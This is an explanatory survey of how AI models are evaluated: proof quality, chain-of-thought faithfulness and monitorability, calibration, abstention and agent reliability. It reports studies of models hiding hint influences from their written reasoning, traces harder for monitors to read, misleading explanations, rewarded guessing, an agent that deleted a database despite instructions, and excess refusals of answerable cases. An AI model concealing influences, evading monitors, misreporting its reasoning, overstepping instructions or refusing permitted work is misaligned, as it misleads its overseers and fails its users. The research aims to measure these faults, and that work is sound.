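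To measure conciseness, a language model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the logic. The proof's score is its original word count divided by its shortened word count. If one model's proof shrinks from 600 words to 200 and another's from 900 to 450, their scores are 3 and 2. The second proof counts as more concise even though it is longer, because a smaller share of it was padding. Two proofs tie if their scores differ by 10% or less of the larger score.

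A judge model also decides which of two proofs needs less calculation, and which is easier to follow. The other two measures look at several proofs by the same model. Adaptivity is the ability to solve a problem by a technique the user asks for. Diversity is the variety of techniques in a model's correct solutions out of four attempts, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of the correct solutions that use technique C. Four solutions with the same technique give 0, and four with different techniques give log 4, or about 1.39. A model that succeeds only once in four attempts also gets 0, however original that one solution is, so the measure is not fully independent of accuracy.

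DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs were the most concise and used the least calculation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the most adaptive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Most of the measures correlated only weakly with accuracy. Prompts could change how a model wrote, often with a moderate drop in correctness, but each model largely kept its default style.

Petrov and colleagues think one direction is clearly preferable only for adaptivity. Conciseness, for example, may not suit a student, who may need steps that an expert would cut. The referees' comments from First Proof suggest that conciseness can both help and hinder experts too. One solution irritated them by explaining that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1, which ProofRank would rightly penalise. But a referee also complained that a correct solution to another problem had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A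 sentence explaining why an approach should work adds nothing to the logic, so a model told to shorten the proof may delete it, and the original will then seem padded.

For Lean proofs, Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, used the decisions of human reviewers as the standard. Volunteers who maintain Mathlib often send a valid proof back for revision, for example because it repeats something the library already has. Caldwell collected 218 pairs, each with the first version of a piece of code and the version that Mathlib accepted. Judge models scored each version separately, from 1 to 10, on five qualities:

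- use of existing library results
- use of Lean's automation
- clarity of structure
- quality of the statement
- adherence to Mathlib's conventions

The judges could search Mathlib as they worked. In one pair, every judge noticed that the first version re-proved a result already in Mathlib, while the accepted version replaced the whole argument with one line.

Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of pairs, at $1.39 per pair. The cheapest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did so in 63.5% of pairs, for about 3 cents. Guessing would give 50%. Running a judge again on the same pairs reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts, so a single score is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting work.

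The 80.8% may also overstate Claude Sonnet 5's ability as a judge. Caldwell used the same model to choose pairs with significant differences, which would favour differences that it can detect. And the accepted versions are public, so any of the judges may have been trained on them.

ProofJudge captures something mathematicians value, since its standard is what Mathlib's reviewers accepted. But they were deciding whether code belongs in a shared library, and a proof can fit the library well without giving anyone a new idea. ProofRank has a similar gap. Petrov and colleagues say that a good proof should contain insight that transfers to other problems, but none of their five measures tests for this directly. Researchers could test for it by giving mathematicians a proof to study and seeing whether it helps them solve a related problem.

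## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace is faithful if it shows what produced the answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong, and a trace can have valid steps without being faithful. For example, flawless reasons don't help a rejected loan applicant if something else decided the case.

The earlier tax problem has an income of 30,000, with the first 10,000 tax-free and the rest taxed at 20%. Suppose the file the model reads also contains an accountant's note giving a figure for the tax.

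| | The written steps produced the answer | The note produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | The model subtracts 10,000, takes 20% of 20,000 and gets 4,000 | The model copies 4,000 from the note, then writes the same calculation |
| **Invalid step** | The model subtracts wrongly, takes 20% of 21,000 and gets 4,200 | The model copies 4,200 from the note, then writes the same wrong calculation |

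The two traces in each row are identical, so nobody can tell them apart by reading. A tester has to change something and see what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

In the simplest experiment, a tester usually asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

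Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models cues to an answer, such as attributing it to an authority or arranging the correct options of example questions in a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models followed these cues without mentioning them. The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats the result as evidence against the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

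Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and leaked information. When models followed a hint, the rate at which they acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9% of the cases where they followed it, and their supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

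These numbers depend heavily on who or what judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers.

| Classifier | All cases | Professor hints only | DeepSeek-R1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 keyword patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Keyword patterns, then a vote of three judge models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
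| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

A trace might begin "The professor suggests C, but let me check" and then argue for C without returning to the professor. This counts as acknowledgment if a mention is enough, but not if the trace must present the hint as a reason. On professor hints, the panel's method accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected two that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel's method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young does not say which classifier is correct and recommends reporting the range of results. The stricter standard is the relevant one for the loan applicant, who could not learn from a passing mention of the postcode that it decided the case.

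Which text the tester reads also matters. Reasoning models write a long trace and then a short answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. The search is crude, because words like "source" and "pattern" can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. A short answer also leaves out most of what is in the trace, so the gap is weak evidence that models conceal the hint. But a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

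Answers also vary by chance from run to run, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness have to allow for this. Some switches to the hinted option would have happened without any hint, and in those cases there was no influence for the trace to mention.

Hint tests also depend on models using the hints. A LessWrong post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, which made the test less informative. The post argues that the method still mostly works.

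### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, and warned against doing so. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the warning relies too much on hint tests. A short text cannot report everything that went on in a large network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting anything it includes.

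To separate the two, they sampled 128 responses per question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the small model Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in metadata or in black squares next to the options, more samples hardly helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

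The measure alone can't establish that conclusion. If 4 of 40 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88, although nine in ten traces omit it. A model that was only occasionally faithful would produce the same rising curve. The flat curves for the other hints don't establish the conclusion either, because a very low rate of mention also gives a nearly flat curve. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so lack of space is not an obvious explanation for the omissions.

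Their causal experiment is stronger evidence. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the traces the model writes for x and x_h, and p the probability the model gives to the hinted answer after a trace.

- **Direct effect:** the average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c). The tester adds the hint but keeps the old trace.
- **Indirect effect:** the average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c). The tester removes the hint but keeps the trace written under its influence.

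The professor hint's indirect effect differed clearly from zero in all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. So the hint changed what the models wrote, and that writing helped change their answers.

That result still would not satisfy the loan applicant. A model influenced by a postcode might write a trace that focuses on the applicant's debts, and that trace might make rejection more likely while hiding the postcode's influence. Zaman and Srivastava say the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence. That reporting is what matters for an appeal, whether one calls its absence unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

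### Editing and deleting steps

Lanham and colleagues (2023) left the question alone and changed the trace. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four versions of this test:

- Cut the trace short and make the model answer at once.
- Insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
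- Reword the first part without changing its meaning, then let the model continue.
- Replace the whole trace with dots.

If the model relies on the content of its trace, rewording the trace should not change the answer, but the other edits should tend to change it. Lanham and colleagues found that the effect varied greatly between tasks.

In the tax example, a tester could change 20,000 to 21,000 in the trace. A model that uses the written figure will answer 4,200, and one that copied the note will still answer 4,000. But a careful model that corrects the planted mistake will also answer 4,000, and the test would count its trace as unfaithful.

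Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, worked one step at a time. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that produce the same answer on their own. Their combined score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

so it is high when most steps matter and few are enough alone. They tested 16 large models on up to six tasks. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had 88.3% necessity and 1.6% sufficiency, for a score of 0.87. GPT-5.4 had 0.1% and 98.2%, for a score of practically zero.

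They then compared accuracy with and without written steps, and sorted the results into three kinds of behaviour. In genuine reasoning, writing steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In decoration, neither is true. In scaffolding, writing steps improves accuracy but individual steps matter little. For example, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

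A trace can be useful even when necessity is low, since Kimi plainly needed to write something. Steps often repeat each other, and a later line may contain the result of the deleted one. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all pointed to the same verdict, so removing any one left four that still supported it. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose from 3–18% to 28–35% in three models they had classed as decorative. The measure therefore depends partly on how much redundancy the question allows. They attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning, but they inferred how Grok-4 was trained partly from its behaviour in the test, which makes that part of the argument circular.

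### Removing a step's content from the weights

Deleting a step from a reasoning trace may not change the answer, because the model may still have the knowledge in that step stored in its parameters. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the knowledge from the model itself. Suppose a model answers that a metal spoon will get hot in soup, and one step in its trace states that metals conduct heat. The tester trains the model to assign that step a low probability, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible, then has it answer the question again without writing a trace. If the answer changes, the step reflected knowledge that the model used.

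In the simplest version, a trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps passes. Zaman and Srivastava found that, by this standard, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that had failed a hint test were faithful. The standard is generous to a ten-step trace, which needs only one passing step. Sun, Wang and colleagues also use the proportion of steps that pass, which would give such a trace a score of 0.1 if only one step passed.

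The method requires access to the weights, and it can test only what the trace contains. If the model based its loan decision on the postcode but the trace never mentions it, there is no step about postcodes to remove.

### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

An applicant who reads that debt was the problem will expect a different result after paying it off. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

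gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

The test covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features. The gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The result was similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

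Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the testers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the men died both times.

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But other models' explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9%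 with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on access to the model's own process, perhaps because different models decide such cases on similar grounds.

Unlike a hint test, this test works on models that ignore hints. But it measures average behaviour, so a good result doesn't help an applicant whose explanation is misleading.

### Do the tests measure the same thing?

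If all these tests measured one property, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues checked this with three small models and two sets of questions. They sampled several traces per question, scored them with one test, and trained the model towards the best-scoring traces. Then they evaluated the trained models with six tests: the four kinds of edit, unlearning, and a comparison of which words in the question influenced the trace and which influenced the answer.

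Training for one kind of edit improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, more than the half expected if the changes were random but far fewer than if the measures were interchangeable. Training for the unlearning test carried over more reliably, with improvements in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the gains were often small. Training for an editing test raised the unlearning score by an average of 0.04 at best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

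They left out hint tests because of the classifier problem Young had found. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so the amount of agreement may differ for the systems people now use. Still, a claim that one model is "more faithful" than another means little without the name of the test.

### Monitorability and legibility

Developers who watch for dangerous behaviour may not need a trace that faithfully records everything behind an answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines whether traces contain enough information for monitoring in practice. It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad rather than as the model's description of itself. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out steps, the trace has to contain some of the work.

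METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the trace that it had done so, according to METR's progress report for June to August 2025. The argument is strongest for complicated actions, such as planning how to break into a computer system. It is weaker for a bias like the one in the loan example, because a model can react to a postcode without writing anything down.

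Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a specified property of the system's behaviour. It differs from faithfulness. A trace may omit most of what influenced an answer and still reveal that the model was cheating, while an accurate trace is no use to a monitor too weak to understand it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases. Earlier tests counted all of these cases as faithful, although many of the traces did not mention the cue. Omitting the cue may not misrepresent the decision, but it deprives a monitor of useful information.

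The direct way to measure monitorability is to give a monitor a set of episodes known to be harmful or harmless. If it catches 60% of the harmful ones from the model's actions alone and 85% when it can also read the trace, the trace adds 25 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the false alarm rate is the same in both conditions.

A trace should also be legible, meaning that a reader can easily follow and check it. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that a judge model calibrated against human ratings score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A high score does not make the trace true. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a trace's usefulness to another reader does not make it true either. They gave weaker models traces from stronger ones, and with complete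 traces the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. But when the weaker models had to answer AIME questions immediately from part of a trace, 94.5% of their first successes came only once the trace had stated the answer.

### What developers disclose

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman published an audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. They looked for five things: outside access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture, legibility, faithfulness, the monitor's detection rate, and how much the trace adds to monitoring. They rated all three companies as fully disclosing the last and only partly disclosing the other four. The companies use different definitions and different, mostly private tests, so outsiders can't compare their models or reproduce the results.

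The disclosures suggest monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without writing a reasoning trace, and it has more control over what it writes in one. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors but described its traces as legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its traces than an earlier version did, although the company's internal scores for unfaithful thinking have been improving. Greater control does not show that a model uses it to mislead anyone.

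The request for architectural details follows from METR's argument, because a network that can do more computation before it writes each word has less need to write out intermediate steps. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra is such a network, with a "looped" design that reuses its layers, but OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. One proposed measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. A developer could report it even for a model whose reasoning traces still look normal.

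### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for an influence in the network's internal activity. Zaman and Srivastava used a technique called the logit lens, which translates activity at intermediate layers into the words it most favours. In traces that never mentioned the professor hint, they found words such as "professor" among the top five candidates at some points, often near the word "answer", at contrast words such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step. The hint was evidently still present in the network as the model wrote, but its presence alone does not show that it decided the answer.

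Changing a model's internal activity gives firmer evidence of what produced an answer than reading that activity does. Zaman and Srivastava note that researchers have found patterns of activity that represent race and gender, and have reduced bias in a model's decisions by altering them. A bank with access to its model's weights could look for a similar pattern for postcodes, suppress it, and run a rejected loan application again. If the model then approved the loan, the applicant would have good grounds for an appeal, even if the reason written in the trace was debt.

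## Can a user rely on a single answer?

A loan officer who gets one decision from a model needs to know how likely that decision is to be right and whether the model would decide the same way again. A benchmark score is an average over many cases, so it gives neither piece of information. The model's stated confidence can help the officer estimate whether the decision is right, and running the same case several times can help show whether the model decides consistently.

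### Stated confidence

To measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

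Suppose a bank asks three models to sort the same 100 loan applications into five risk grades, and each model gets 70 right. The last column gives each model's discrimination, or AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
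|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident | 100% on 60, 80% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bank decide which applications to recheck. The overconfident model is badly calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the sorted model does. The bank can correct for this by reading "100%" as 90% and "80%" as 40%, but no relabelling will help the flat model. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones, so the two models get almost the same score even though their faults differ.

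Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give more extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it gets every question wrong, and the largest possible error if it gets every question right.

### Answering only some of the questions

In selective answering, the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. A tester can plot the error rate on the questions it answers against the share it answers. The sorted model has a 30% error rate if it answers everything and 10% if it answers only its 60 most confident cases. The flat model's expected error rate stays at 30% however few questions it answers, because it has no basis for choosing which ones to answer.

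The overconfident model has the same curve as the sorted one because the curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. But the effect of a threshold also depends on their values. If the bank accepts any answer with more than 75% confidence, the sorted model will answer 60 applications and get 6 wrong, while the overconfident model will answer all 100 and get 30 wrong.

### Grading that rewards guessing

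Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give developers no reason to build a model that declines to answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, more than declining does. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to choose the ones that guess.

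"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used evaluations, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric can still rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong.

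Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% it should decline, because it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

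This scoring separates the bank's three models, which have the same accuracy when they answer everything. Suppose each answers only when its stated confidence is above 75%. The sorted model then scores 54 − 6 × 3 = 36 points, the flat model declines every case and scores 0, and the overconfident model scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

Testers have long penalized errors, but usually without telling the model. If they state the penalty, they can ask the same questions under several different penalties and see whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. The model doesn't have to report its confidence as a number.

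In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest. So o4-mini scored higher on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

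Kalai and colleagues also tested four stronger models on SimpleQA, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated a penalty for wrong answers that varied between tests. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have done. SimpleQA tests recall, so these results may not carry over to problems that take many steps. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, which makes ordinary questions the more realistic test.

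Outcome-based training creates the same incentive as right-or-wrong grading. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this training often makes calibration worse, and that adding a Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Training examples matter too. When Sun and colleagues prepared the first training stage for ReFIne, they discarded solutions with wrong answers. This left mostly high confidence scores, so they had to lower some of them to include examples of doubt.

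### Declining when no answer exists

Even the most capable model can't answer some questions with confidence. For example, a user might say that their dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and ask how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A good response is to ask for the weight. Abstention includes asking for missing information, as well as saying "I don't know".

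In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some that lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise, or had no known answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Letting one of them write more reasoning raised its accuracy but generally either failed to improve its abstention or made it worse. The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

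Those models are now old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared fairly small reasoning models from six families with 83 people. One set of questions contained school mathematics problems, each missing one necessary value. Every reasoning model identified unanswerable questions less reliably than people did. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning trace at most, but kept writing.

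The comparison somewhat favors the people. They saw examples of both kinds of question and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to decline in their own words, though their instructions did warn that information might be missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found a wider gap between performance on answering and on abstaining in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, which they attribute to the reasoning training. But the gap would also widen if the training improved the answers and left abstention unchanged.

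The weakness seems at least partly correctable. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models by rewarding correct responses and penalising any reasoning that continued after the models had established whether anything was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning traces became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

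The effect of more reasoning varies. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models that plan a robot's actions will decline unsuitable instructions. In its tests, more reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 models abstain less. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed psychiatric cases from incomplete information 24.2% of the time with no written reasoning, 18.9% with up to 128 tokens of reasoning, and 23.2% with up to 2,048. At the largest budget, it also declined 71.4% of the cases with enough information. A test with only incomplete cases would not have shown this excess caution.

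*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against both faults. It tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as databases and booking sites. An automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask a question in the other. An agent earns credit only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

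The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. How well a model did the tasks poorly predicted how well it declined. Some agents acted first and objected afterwards. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel, then find no suitable seat and report the problem to a traveller who now has no flight. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the low scores are too widespread to be due to chance.

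### Asking the same question again

Confidence and abstention concern one attempt. To find out whether a success was luck, a tester has to repeat the question. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate of pass^k, the probability that k attempts all succeed, is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, C(8, 3) = 56 of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, so the estimate is 56/120 = 0.467. Cubing the observed success rate gives 0.8³ = 0.512, but this method overestimates on average because the rate is itself an estimate. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates for each problem. Unlike accuracy, it distinguishes system A, which always solves the same half of the problems, from system B, which has an even chance of solving each one.

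A pass^k score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran agents on 161 general tasks and reported pass^3 at several reasoning settings. Moving from the low to the high setting raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 57.8% and 61.5%.

A user who has no answer key can ask twice and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues automated this on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they were not. The effect on ordinary questions follows from their published scores:

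| Model | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers with the check | Share of the remaining answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% of questions | 9% of questions | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% |

The check removed many errors, but more than a third of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 gave twice were still wrong. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it, and one that misreads a tax rule may do so the same way every time. Although disagreement is a good reason to distrust an answer, agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right. The check also lowered accuracy in all four models because it discarded some correct answers, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would leave it out.

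### The reliability of agents

A wrong answer can do little harm if someone reads it before acting on it, but agents act on their own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe, among other cases, a coding assistant that deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. They draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

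They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task.

| Dimension | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared outcomes, actions and costs across the five runs | Outcomes varied in every model, with little improvement over time |
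| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats; rewording affected some much more than others |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Had a judge model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

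The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because averaging it in would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

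Part of the lag may come from how the study measures consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the maximum, while an agent that succeeds twice in five runs scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The score therefore falls when an agent goes from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, and it can recover only when the agent succeeds almost every time. The formula does reflect something users care about, since a task that always fails is easier to plan around than one that fails at random. But agents may have become more useful even if their consistency scores stayed flat.

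Faulty tests can also make an agent look unreliable. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so only 26 remain. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks and found that removing them improved calibration most noticeably. An agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. More generally, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge.

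### How much reliability is enough?

An assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful to a programmer who reviews every suggestion. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same rate may be unacceptable when nobody checks the work. If an unattended agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, even 99.9% reliability means an average of one mistake a day. That may be tolerable for small refunds that staff can reverse, but not for deleted records. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

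Demonstrating a higher success rate takes many more trials, as with the hospital's drug doses. The table gives the smallest number of independent trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least the one stated.

| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

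Five runs of a task can show that an agent is erratic, but not that it is dependable, because an agent with a 55% chance of success will succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. Repeating one task many times measures reliability on that task alone. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but they cover only 30 tasks, and an agent that always succeeds on those could always fail on a 31st. The tester needs many different tasks to learn how the agent will do in general use, and several runs of each to learn whether its successes are repeatable.

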